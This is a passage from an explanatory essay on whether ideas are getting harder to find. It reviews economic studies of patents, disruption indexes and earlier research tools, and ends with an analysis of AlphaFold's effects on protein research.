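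Patents predicted half a percentage point of growth in both periods, while the other sources of growth shrank. More than half of the slowdown came from employment, so much of it reflects slower hiring rather than slower productivity growth. The figure in the "everything else" row is also somewhat too high for the earlier period, because sales by finance and real estate firms entered the data only when the Census Bureau began surveying those firms in 1992.

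Growth in sales per worker, a more direct measure of productivity, rose until the early 1990s and then declined, ending close to its 1977–82 level, after adjusting for firms' patents, size and age. Fort and colleagues conclude that something common to all firms has held back growth and that the returns to each firm's own ideas have not fallen.

That common component is hard to interpret because it includes spillovers. Suppose new patents help their owners as much as before but are less useful to everyone else. The estimated link between a firm's patents and its own growth would stay strong, and the loss would appear in the common component. This could happen because ideas spread more slowly or because they have become less useful to build on, and the firm records can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

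### How much patents can show

Patents cover only some ideas. Firms keep others secret, and many improvements in how people work never lead to a patent application. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones and could be getting harder to find.

Firms may also have become more willing to patent, which would raise patents per dollar without more invention. Comparisons within firms allow for changes in law or habit that affected every firm equally, but they can't separate them from a general change in how hard ideas are to find. Easier patenting could therefore hide a real decline in research productivity.

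The estimates are not causal either. A firm that sees a promising opportunity may both spend more on research and obtain more patents, in which case the estimates would overstate the effect of spending. Fort and colleagues reply that such opportunities could produce a rising elasticity only if they became more important over time, which would be odd if ideas were running out. This is a reasonable defense of the trend but not of the size of the estimates. Sales per worker is also an imperfect measure of productivity, since a firm can raise it by outsourcing its manufacturing.

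Less encouragingly, an earlier version of the paper found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen, according to Asterisk, judging by how much a company's share price moved when it received a patent. The 2026 version omits this result. Asterisk interprets the fall as a sign that markets reward good technology less than before, but the average would also fall if firms patented more minor inventions or if new inventions were smaller improvements.

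### Are ideas being fished out?

Economists say that ideas are being "fished out" if each discovery leaves fewer or harder ones for later researchers. Klüppel and Knott tested this in *Are ideas being fished out?* by estimating knowledge production in American firms. They found that firms produced more new knowledge when the existing stock was larger. This implies a β below one in the notation above, unless improving methods account for the increase. The result is evidence against fishing out in the strict sense, but, as with patents per dollar, percentage growth could still become harder to achieve.

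Knott's research quotient measures a firm's research productivity as the percentage increase in revenue that goes with a 1 percent increase in research spending. If ideas had become harder for everyone to find, the best firms' research quotients should have fallen along with the average, but the highest research quotient in the sample rose over time.

A Manhattan Institute article on Knott's work notes that one exceptional technology company could raise the maximum even if every other industry struggled. The maximum also tends to rise when there are more firms to compare. The maximum therefore shows that some firms found ways to do productive research, but it is weaker evidence about what most firms could do.

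Klüppel and Knott found that average research productivity still declined from year to year after they adjusted for research labor and the stock of knowledge. The remaining decline was common to all firms, as in Fort and colleagues' growth estimates.

Competition may explain some of it. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, found that research by American manufacturers had a larger effect on their output in 2018 than in 1976. But their rivals' research had also become more effective, so each firm's innovations went out of date sooner, and it had to do more research to replace them. Better research tools could make innovations go out of date even faster, because rivals would have the tools too.

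### When good ideas don't spread

An industry's productivity depends on how much of the work its most productive firms do. Suppose one firm produces $200 of output per hour, another produces $100, and each accounts for half the hours worked. The industry average is $150. If the better firm invents something that raises its output to $220 per hour, but its share of the hours falls to 40 percent, the industry average falls to $148 despite the invention.

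Asterisk argues that American markets have moved in this direction. It cites Ryan Decker and co-authors, who found that the average firm's productivity kept growing as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites a model by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates in which most of the decline in business dynamism (the entry and growth of new firms) comes from lagging firms catching up with industry leaders more slowly. Akcigit and Ates interpret this as a sign that knowledge is spreading more slowly. Asterisk points out that firms could fail to catch up for other reasons, such as regulation or the market power of established companies.

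*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds another possible cause, slower labor force growth, which reduced the rate at which people start companies. It was published by the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, and it cites his finding with Alex Tabarrok that federal regulation alone could not explain the loss of dynamism. None of these causes is well established, and several probably operate together.

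The market-side explanation fits the slowdown in productivity growth better than it fits the fact that growth didn't speed up as research spending rose. If research productivity had stayed constant in Bloom and colleagues' sense, a 2.9-fold rise in research spending would have nearly tripled growth. Weak competition and slow adoption would have had to cancel about two thirds of that growth. They also don't explain why research productivity fell in computer chips, since the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on which firms gain market share.

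A research tool that helps firms invent more may add little to economic growth if the inventions stay inside a few companies. In Fort and colleagues' figures, patents predict half a percentage point of annual sales growth at patenting firms. If a better tool doubled that contribution, those firms would grow half a percentage point faster per year, assuming that the patents cause the growth and leaving aside any benefit to other firms. The Economic Innovation Group similarly argues that millions of new AI "geniuses" might not produce a productivity boom unless their ideas reach the rest of the economy.

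If the slow spread of knowledge from leading firms to lagging ones accounts for some of the measured decline in research productivity, Bloom and colleagues overestimated how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. The true β for the whole economy would be lower than their estimate, and better tools would eventually have a larger effect wherever firms adopt the results. AI might also help lagging firms learn what the leaders know, which would raise productivity without any new discoveries.

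### Disruptive papers and patents

Firm records say little about academic science, which produces papers more often than products. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that both had become less disruptive. Their measure, the CD index, rests on the idea that a disruptive work makes people stop citing what came before it. The formula is

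CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 5, the index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5 + 5), or 0.25. The index runs from −1, for work that consolidates earlier research, to 1, for work that displaces it. The main results use citations from the first five years. In the preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the average index fell fastest in the early decades, and for patents it began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

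Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of the decline to database errors. If the database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A software bug had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score from the original study's charts, but its averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues excluded them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents listed as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such errors are more common in older records, which makes old work look more disruptive than it was.

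Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, where they reran the critics' statistical model and still found a decline. For papers, the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also objected that the critics had drawn the 100 papers in their spot check from a poorer database. Of those papers, 48 were also in the original study's database, and 45 of the 48 had their references recorded correctly. That weakens the spot check for papers, but it doesn't explain why the decline nearly vanished when Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores from the original data.

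*Nature* published a version of the critique and a reply in August 2026. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' work, told Vrije Universiteit Brussel that the correction shows only that the original study was not a reliable basis for saying science had become less groundbreaking. He said it does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Even with perfect records, growing reference lists would still lower the disruption index. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli report that the average list grew from 9 works in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. A longer list is more likely to include a famous paper that thousands of others cite, which increases R. In the example above, raising R from 5 to 85 cuts the index from 0.25 to 0.05, although researchers cite the paper itself exactly as before. In *The disruption index suffers from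 citation inflation* (2024), the same researchers adjusted for this and found that disruptiveness rose very slightly from 2005 to 2015.

Park and colleagues answer that the decline also appears in a version of the index without R. Petersen and colleagues reply that this version has its own bias, because authors increasingly cite their own earlier work, which raises B. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that more than 100 studies have found declining disruptiveness. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because studies that use similar indexes can share the same errors. One inventory, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), also lists Holst and colleagues' critique among the studies that find a decline.

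Even an undisputed fall in the average would not show that research productivity had fallen. The index doesn't measure research effort, and its average drops if scientists publish the same number of disruptive papers alongside many more ordinary ones. The index is also a poor guide to the value of research tools. Petersen and colleagues quote a comparison in which Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which cited 6 works, scored 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome sequence, which cited 452, scored −0.017, in the bottom 6 percent, although biologists have used the sequence as a research tool ever since.

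## Studies of earlier research tools

Many factors affect patents, citations and TFP, so these measures can't isolate the effect of a single tool. Comparing laboratories that own a tool with those that don't is also misleading, because the most productive laboratories tend to buy the best equipment. Economists therefore look for cases in which a tool arrived, became cheaper or disappeared for reasons unrelated to anyone's research plans.

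Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much output changed among the people an event affected, then subtracts the change among similar people it didn't affect. If the affected group goes from 10 papers a year to 12 while the other group goes from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is one paper a year. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general rise in publishing. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

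### A video game sensor

On November 4, 2010, Microsoft released Kinect, a $150 sensor that let people control video games by moving their bodies. A week later a Spanish student, Héctor Martín, published software that connected it to ordinary computers. Microsoft had opposed such efforts, which is good evidence that it hadn't planned Kinect as a research tool. Earlier depth cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000, and researchers had to write their own programs to clean up the images and follow movement, while Kinect did much of this automatically.

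In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) compared publications in computer science and electrical engineering in the four years before the launch and the four years after. They matched researchers who already worked on motion sensing with others who had similar publication and collaboration records. After the launch, the motion-sensing experts published about 9 percent more than their matches.

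Newcomers, who began publishing on motion sensing only after the launch, published 65 percent more than their matches. They published 36 percent more even without counting their motion-sensing papers. One of them, who had studied sound waves, later developed a way to detect seizures in infants from sound and video. Furman and Teodoridis argue that newcomers gained most because the sensor substituted for expertise they lacked.

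The newcomers' figure is much less reliable than the experts', because Furman and Teodoridis could identify newcomers only by what they did after the launch. A researcher who was very productive over the next four years had more chances to write a paper on motion sensing, so the group probably includes many people whose output would have risen without Kinect. The experts had entered the field before Kinect existed, so their 9 percent figure doesn't have this problem. Deep learning could also have helped the experts, since a breakthrough in 2012 led to rapid advances in their wider field, computer vision. But the gap between the experts and their matches opened in 2011, which fits Kinect better.

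The experts also covered about 5 percent more distinct topics a year, and the newcomers covered 43 percent more. People who publish more usually cover more topics, so at least part of this increase probably comes from the extra papers.

Kinect also changed who worked with whom. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) found that once the sensor was available, teams had less need for motion-sensing specialists, and specialists from other fields joined this research by working with generalists. The tool reduced the burden of knowledge because people could use motion data without years of training in how to produce it.

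### Fires, floods and lost equipment

In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university put the cost at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) collected 102 events that damaged laboratories, including fires, natural disasters, technical failures and attacks by activists. They left out events that killed or injured scientists and those caused by obvious carelessness. They compared the heads of 244 damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists at other institutions.

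After the damage, laboratory heads published 16 percent fewer papers than their matches, a loss of about 0.6 papers a year. The gap remained up to 20 years later. The decline was about twice as large for papers in the most-cited 5 percent as for those in the least-cited half.

Several comparisons link the decline to the loss of equipment itself. Scientists with undamaged laboratories in the same departments showed no significant decline, and neither did those who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment. In most sciences, a paper's last author runs the laboratory and its first author did most of the work. The number of papers with the laboratory head as last author fell by about 18 percent, but the number with the head as first author did not fall. If distress or lost motivation were the main cause, first-author papers should have fallen too.

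The effect also depended on what the laboratory lost. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within a few years. The lasting decline occurred among those who lost things they had made themselves, such as instruments, engineered animals and collections of specimens. Their output, weighted by journal standing, fell by about 24 percent, and they moved toward new topics. Within this group, the heads of older laboratories changed topics most and eventually recovered, perhaps because their old materials were already losing value. Baruffaldi and Gaessler caution that the comparisons between types of loss are not causal, because laboratories that build their own equipment may differ in other ways.

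A homemade instrument takes a researcher years to build, so losing one is partly a loss of labor. The results support the view that research capital matters, but they don't show that buying more standard equipment would raise output by a similar amount.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016), an earlier study, appears to conflict with these findings. It compares how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of university buildings affected German and Austrian universities. A 10 percent loss of physical capital lowered a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the effect faded. A 10 percent loss of scientists had a lasting effect, lowering output by 0.2 standard deviations.

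The two studies are compatible, because a department can rebuild with modern equipment and hire new people, while an individual scientist can't recover 14 years of breeding. Waldinger's comparison doesn't show whether money is better spent on scientists or buildings, since 10 percent of a university's scientists doesn't cost the same as 10 percent of its buildings.

A fire at a supplier can also harm scientists' work. Baruffaldi et al. (2020) studied one that interrupted the supply of laboratory mice. The effect was greatest for scientists who had no substitute for the mice, and affected scientists turned toward topics that were new to them.

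### A particle accelerator near Oxford

The Diamond Light Source is a synchrotron, a circular particle accelerator that produces light, including X-rays, for studying objects as small as molecules and atoms. It cost about £380 million and opened in January 2007. The British government first planned to build it at Daresbury, near Manchester, but chose a site near Oxford after a heated public dispute.

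Helmers and Overman (2013), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, used Daresbury as the comparison. Daresbury and Diamond's site were both already research centers, so any general tendency for research to concentrate in such places should have affected them similarly. In a summary of the final version for the London School of Economics, they report that scientists within 25 kilometers of Diamond produced about 11 percent more articles because they were near it. The increase includes articles by people who never used the machine, and Helmers and Overman attribute this part of it to scientists learning from one another.

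Most of the increase came from a larger number of scientists working nearby, mainly new scientists rather than existing ones who had moved. In the idea production function, that is mostly a rise in research effort (S), so the 11 percent increase is weak evidence on whether Diamond made each scientist more productive (q).

The main weakness is that Daresbury's older synchrotron closed in August 2008, and any resulting fall in research there would exaggerate Diamond's effect. Helmers and Overman checked for this by adding a third research center, in Newcastle, to the comparison. The study still rests on a single new facility and only four years of publications after it opened. It also measures where in Britain research took place, and Helmers and Overman point out that research could have grown elsewhere in the country too.

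### An early computer network

BITNET was a computer network that let academics at different American universities exchange email in the 1980s. Because universities joined at different times, *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) could use papers in seven leading engineering journals to examine whether universities published together more often once they were connected.

Collaboration increased, and middle-ranked universities benefited most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide a project into specialized tasks. The increase was largest between universities in the same area, so email seems to have helped most when researchers could also meet in person.

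However, universities chose when to join, and those planning more outside projects may have joined early. Counting joint papers also can't show whether total output rose, because two researchers who write a paper together may each write one fewer alone.

*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that inventors connected to a university patented substantially more after it joined BITNET, an early computer network. The additional patents came from new teams and were closely related to science. Company inventors with no university connections did not patent more. This makes it less likely that a local economic boom caused the increase, since a boom should have helped those inventors too. It also suggests that the network's benefits didn't quickly reach people outside it.

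### Access to mice, genes, cells and satellite images

High prices or legal restrictions can keep most researchers from using a tool for years after it is invented. In the late 1990s, the NIH reached agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper and easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on those mice with research that built on engineered mice the agreements didn't cover. Research using the covered mice increased significantly, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of questions.

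One argument for strong intellectual property rights is that inventors will create fewer tools if others can use them cheaply. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, but academics made many of them and may care less about profit than companies do. They also found that more new researchers entered the area. The main doubt about the comparison is that the NIH had the most reason to negotiate over the mice scientists most wanted, and interest in those mice might have grown faster anyway.

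Heidi Williams studied a similar restriction on gene sequences in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). The public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, both sequenced the human genome. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it restricted the gene's use until the public project sequenced it too, which took up to two years. Williams estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 percent. The public project may have reached the more promising genes first, which would exaggerate the estimate. Williams addressed this partly by following the same genes before and after they became free to use.

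Biological resource centers store cells and microbes and supply them to researchers. Their effect is hard to measure because scientists tend to deposit their most important materials, and the papers describing those materials would attract many citations anyway. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern therefore studied collections that moved to a center for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance. After the move, other scientists cited the associated papers more than they cited comparable papers. The centers also verify the identity of their samples, so the study can't separate the benefit of easier access from the benefit of more reliable materials. Stern told MIT News that both matter.

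High prices and restrictions can also keep researchers from using data. NASA's Landsat program has photographed the Earth from space since the 1970s, but for much of that time the images were expensive and sharing them was restricted. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) examined about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors and matched them to almost 3,000 places the authors had studied. As the price fell and the restrictions eased, the quantity and quality of research with Landsat images rose substantially, and scientists with fewer resources benefited disproportionately. But we can't tell from a sample of papers that use Landsat what the same authors would have worked on otherwise. Computers also became much better at handling large images over these decades, which would have increased such research even at the old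 prices.

### How the results compare

The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable, because they measure changes in different things.

| Event | What the researchers counted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of Kinect, existing experts | Papers per researcher | +9% |
| Arrival of Kinect, newcomers | Papers per researcher | +65% |
| Damage to a laboratory | Papers per laboratory head | −16% |
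| Opening of Diamond | Papers within 25 km | +11% |
| Celera's restrictions on genes | Later research and products per gene | −20 to −30% |

Apart from the Kinect newcomers, whose figure is probably too high, the effects range from about 10 to 30 percent. Those are large changes for a single tool, though none is close to the doubling of research productivity in the earlier model. Even this range may be too high, because economists usually study tools that attracted attention and journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

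The evidence on who benefits is more consistent. Outsiders to motion sensing, researchers new to engineered mice, middle-ranked universities on BITNET and poorly funded users of Landsat all seem to have gained more than established groups. Each study has different weaknesses and the fields are unrelated, so a single error is unlikely to explain all the results. One likely reason established groups gained less is that they already had some way of doing the work, such as an expensive camera or a well-connected colleague, so a cheap alternative saved them less. Baruffaldi and Gaessler cite a 2019 study by Samantha Zyontz as evidence that the cost of gene-editing tools also affects who works together.

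A change of topic is harder to interpret. Some researchers explored new subjects because access to mice or satellite images gave them new opportunities, but others did so because a fire had destroyed the laboratories they needed to continue their old work. Counts of new topics therefore don't show by themselves that a tool has improved research.

### From one field to the whole economy

A difference-in-differences estimate can be correct about a field and still give the wrong total for research as a whole. Suppose two fields each produce 100 papers a year, and a new tool appears in the first. The first field's output rises to 110, partly because researchers leave the second field, whose output falls to 95. The method gives an effect of 15 papers, although the two fields together produce only 5 more. The method can also underestimate the total. If the second field instead benefits from the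 first field's discoveries and its output rises to 105, the method gives an effect of 5 papers, although the two fields together produce 15 more.

Most tools also affect only a small part of research. Furman and Teodoridis's sample contained about 183,000 researchers in computer science and electrical engineering, of whom about 7 percent already worked on motion sensing. If Kinect led those experts to publish 9 percent more, and everyone in the sample would otherwise have published at a similar rate, it raised the sample's total output by about 0.6 percent. Including the newcomers, if each published 65 percent more, raises this to about 4 percent.

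Even if every field of research received a tool as good as Kinect, the effect on the economy would be modest. With β at 3, a one-time 0.6 percent increase in research output, the lower estimate, eventually raises TFP by about 0.2 percent, or about ten weeks of growth at 1 percent a year. A 4 percent increase, the higher estimate, raises it by 1.3 percent. In the earlier example of steadily improving methods, research productivity had to rise 3 percent every year to add one percentage point to growth. That would require about five tools like Kinect in every field every year by the lower estimate, or about three every four years by the higher one. The result therefore depends heavily on how many of the newcomers' extra papers Kinect caused.

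These calculations treat a paper as an idea that raises productivity, but many papers don't raise it. A few studies measure a tool's effect on something closer to a commercial result. Williams's estimates include medical tests for genetic conditions as well as research papers. In *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2022), Abhishek Nagaraj found that the rate of major gold discoveries in a region nearly doubled after Landsat had mapped it. Gold discoveries are much closer to economic output than papers are, but mining companies may have explored the mapped regions instead of others, in which case discoveries increased less worldwide than in those regions.

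In other respects, studies of single fields understate the effects of tools. Most follow researchers for only a few years, but Fieldhouse and Mertens found that public research took 8 to 15 years to have a clear effect on business productivity. Such studies also miss uses in distant fields. Physicists developed nuclear magnetic resonance in the 1940s to study atomic nuclei. Chemists later used it to work out the structure of molecules, and it eventually led to the MRI scanner. Even a careful study of the technique's effect on physics papers from 1946 to 1950 would have missed nearly all of its value.

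### Histories of major discoveries

Historians can study a tool's use over centuries, and several have concluded that new instruments drive scientific progress. In *Of Sealing Wax and String* (1984), Derek de Solla Price argued that new techniques of observation and experiment often start scientific revolutions, and that theory follows. Galileo's telescope is the classic example. In *Scientific Instrumentation and University Research* (1992), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described how instruments, such as those for nuclear magnetic resonance, spread from the field they were built for to others. He regarded instruments as the capital goods of research, comparable to machine tools in manufacturing.

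In *Redefining the Scientific Method* (2024), Alexander Krauss examined all the Nobel Prize discoveries in science, along with other major discoveries, instead of relying on selected examples. He found that about a quarter of those made since 1900 did not follow the textbook method of observing, experimenting and testing a hypothesis, but that all the discoveries required sophisticated methods or instruments, such as particle accelerators, X-ray techniques or statistics.

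Even a complete list of discoveries leaves out the projects that failed, so it cannot show whether projects with new instruments succeeded more often. Suppose scientists carry out 10,000 projects that lead to 100 major discoveries, 80 of which used a new instrument. If 1,000 of the projects used new instruments, 8 percent of those succeeded, compared with 0.2 percent of the others, so the instruments look very valuable. The list would be the same if 8,000 of the projects had used new instruments, but the success rate would then be 1 percent with or without them.

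Krauss's category is so broad that it makes this problem worse. Most unsuccessful research in the twentieth century also used statistics or advanced equipment. If every major discovery and nearly every failure used sophisticated methods, those methods can't explain why some projects succeeded and others didn't. Histories that include only successes also omit the cost of instruments that produced no discoveries, so they can't show whether money spent on tools does more good than money spent on scientists.

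Studies of earlier research tools can show that a particular discovery was impossible without a particular tool. Even the most skilled astronomer could not have described Jupiter's moons in detail without a telescope. Physicists predicted the Higgs particle in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, after they had built an accelerator powerful enough to produce it.

Histories of research tools are more informative when several people make the same discovery soon after a tool appears. Dutch spectacle makers were producing telescopes by 1608. Between late 1610 and the end of 1611, Thomas Harriot in England, Johannes Fabricius and Christoph Scheiner in Germany, and Galileo in Italy all observed sunspots through telescopes. This timing suggests that the telescope, more than any one person's talent, determined when Europeans began to study sunspots closely. However, large sunspots are sometimes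 visible to the naked eye, and Chinese astronomers had recorded them many centuries earlier.

Major discoveries are also too rare for most of the field studies to capture. If a tool makes one great discovery possible but leaves the number of papers unchanged, a count of papers will show no effect. Historians will notice the discovery, but they will probably overlook the tools that led to nothing comparable. To estimate how often a new instrument leads to a major discovery, researchers would have to list every instrument introduced in a given period, including those that scientists soon abandoned, and trace what became of each.

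## How AlphaFold changed protein research

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape determines what the protein does in a cell and which other molecules can attach to it. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists who know the protein's shape can design molecules to fit it. For example, researchers found early in the AIDS epidemic that HIV cannot reproduce without one of its own proteins, a protease. Structural biologists published the protease's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to block the protease, and one of those molecules, saquinavir, became an approved drug in 1995.

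Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA. Working out its shape by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) gives a range of $100,000 to $300,000. Since the 1970s, researchers have published about 130,000 distinct structures, which cover less than 0.1 percent of known proteins.

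AlphaFold, a deep learning program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind competition in late 2020, its second version scored nearly 90 out of 100, about the level the judges consider comparable to experimental results. Until 2016, winning scores had rarely passed 40. In July 2021, DeepMind released the program and 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later it had posted more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for this work.

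AlphaFold's release suits a before-and-after study for some of the same reasons as the Kinect sensor's release. It was sudden, it surprised the field, and every laboratory got access at once. AlphaFold also does one well-defined task, so economists know which human work it might replace.

### Experiments continued

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. Researchers kept depositing structures at the same rate or slightly faster after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, which suggests that predictions were not good substitutes for experiments. By the end of the period, more than 60 percent of new deposits used data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. The number of papers reporting new structures in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also held steady.

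One explanation is that predictions leave important questions open. AlphaFold usually gives a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need to know its shape with a drug attached. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which about 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were significantly out of position. Another possibility is that specialists keep doing the work they trained for even when it is no longer worth doing. Steady publication in leading journals is some evidence against this, but the journals' reviewers are often specialists in the same work.

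Researchers used AlphaFold's predictions mostly to help with experiments. About three quarters of the experimental structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the protein's shape from how the rays scatter. That last step is much easier with the structure of a similar protein as a template. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30 percent of their amino acid sequence. Before AlphaFold could predict structures for use as templates, someone had to have solved the similar protein's structure by experiment.

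Before AlphaFold's release, researchers used templates about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a solved relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. Where researchers used a template and named it, the template was an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures without a solved relative, compared with about 10 percent of those with one. The timing and pattern make it very likely that AlphaFold narrowed the gap.

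AlphaFold could only slightly increase the total number of experimental structures deposited, because about 13 percent of them were of proteins with no relative whose structure was already known. Even if AlphaFold had increased that group by half, total deposits would have risen by 6 or 7 percent.

### Research on proteins without an earlier structure

Many more scientists use protein structures than determine them. To measure AlphaFold's effect on these users, Hill and Stein took 546,646 proteins from a database whose curators link each protein to the important papers about it, and excluded papers that reported structures. About 8 percent of the proteins had an experimental structure before July 2021, so AlphaFold's prediction added little for them, and they are the control group. The other 92 percent are the treated group, because AlphaFold gave scientists a structure where they had none.

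From 2017 to 2020, the average solved protein had about nine times as many papers as the average unsolved one, so Hill and Stein compared percentage growth in the two groups, which had followed similar trends before the release. Afterward, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on solved ones, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the difference was 35 to 40 percent.

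Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, had found a protein on zebrafish eggs, called Bouncer, that is essential for fertilization, but didn't know how sperm recognize it. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a little-known sperm protein suggested that the protein joins two others in a complex that attaches to Bouncer. The laboratory then confirmed this by experiment.

The increase is relative and doesn't show that scientists did more research in total. Recorded papers per year fell in both groups after 2021. When each paper is divided among its proteins, the count fell 39 percent for solved proteins and 26 percent for unsolved ones, a relative gain of about 22 percent for unsolved proteins (0.74 divided by 0.61). Much of the fall may be because curators haven't yet added recent papers. But even with complete records, scientists could produce a relative gain just by switching from solved to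 unsolved proteins. If the total number of papers had stayed the same, a 22 percent relative gain would require only about 11 percent more papers on unsolved proteins and 9 percent fewer on solved ones.

Citations give only weak evidence that AlphaFold caused the shift. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 percent more often than papers on solved proteins, as one would expect if AlphaFold was responsible. But only about 2 percent of all the papers cited them, so AlphaFold can't explain a shift of 16 to 25 percent unless most scientists who relied on its predictions failed to cite it. Hill and Stein think many did not cite it, which is plausible because the database is free and takes seconds to consult.

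Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, support this result with different data. They used software to find the genes mentioned in 2.9 million biomedical papers and a language model to judge which papers relied on structural information. Among those that did, the share studying genes without an experimental structure had been falling but began rising after 2021. By 2025 it was about 5 percentage points higher than the trend in other papers would predict. This makes it less likely that Hill and Stein's result came from a change in what their database's curators chose to include.

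The shift toward neglected subjects resembles what happened when Landsat images became cheaper. It is probably beneficial, since biologists had concentrated on a few familiar proteins, partly out of habit. But a paper on an obscure protein isn't necessarily worth more than one on a familiar protein.

### No detectable change in early drug research

Before a company develops a drug, chemists test whether candidate molecules attach to the target protein. Hill and Stein counted these tests in ChEMBL, a public database, and compared the same two groups of proteins. They estimate that testing on unsolved proteins rose 2 percent relative to testing on solved ones. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from a 22 percent fall to a 34 percent rise.

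The data are therefore consistent with no effect, but also with an increase as large as the 16 to 25 percent in basic research. The estimate is imprecise because testing is concentrated on very few proteins. Only about 1 percent of the proteins had any recorded test between 2017 and 2024, while a single protein that many antidepressants target has more than 16,000 results in the database. Drug companies also keep many of their tests secret, so ChEMBL could miss an increase there.

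If there really was no increase, a shortage of possible targets is probably not the reason. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that up to 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets, but approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of them. They suggest that chemists need to know more than a protein's shape before they start testing molecules. Biologists first have to establish what the protein does and whether changing its activity would help patients, which takes experiments in cells and animals. A predicted structure can help them choose which experiments to do, but they still have to do them.

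### How users can gain while the total stays flat

Another study seems to contradict the flat total. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who cited AlphaFold with other structural biologists and found that those who cited it deposited 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab, the policy research group where Ampudia Vicente and Richardson work, says it kept control of the methods and conclusions.

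Both results can be right. Suppose researchers who later use AlphaFold produce 200 of a field's 1,000 structures a year. The table shows two ways their output could rise 45 percent relative to everyone else's.

| | Before | Users gain, others unchanged | Users gain, others lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures by users | 200 | 290 | 266 |
| Structures by others | 800 | 800 | 734 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,090 | 1,000 |

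In the middle case the total rises by 9 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes over several years. In the last case it doesn't rise at all, which could happen if the users attracted students, grants or equipment time that would otherwise have gone to their colleagues.

The last column could also describe a field in which AlphaFold had no effect. If the researchers who chose to use it were already about to produce more structures, their output would still rise from 200 to 266. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to limit this problem, which economists call selection, by comparing scientists with similar publication records, fields and locations. They acknowledge that AlphaFold users may still have been more innovative or better funded. Publication records also don't show which scientists have promising projects under way.

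They count a scientist as a user after he or she cites AlphaFold, which adds to the problem because someone who publishes many structures has more opportunities to cite it. The figure for newcomers in the Kinect study had the same weakness. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Zhengyi Yu, 2026) gives further reason to suspect selection. According to Hill and Stein's summary, highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and its arrival widened the citation gap between them and less-cited researchers. Several earlier tools seem to have helped less established groups most, but even a free tool may favor established laboratories if they are better equipped to follow up on its predictions.

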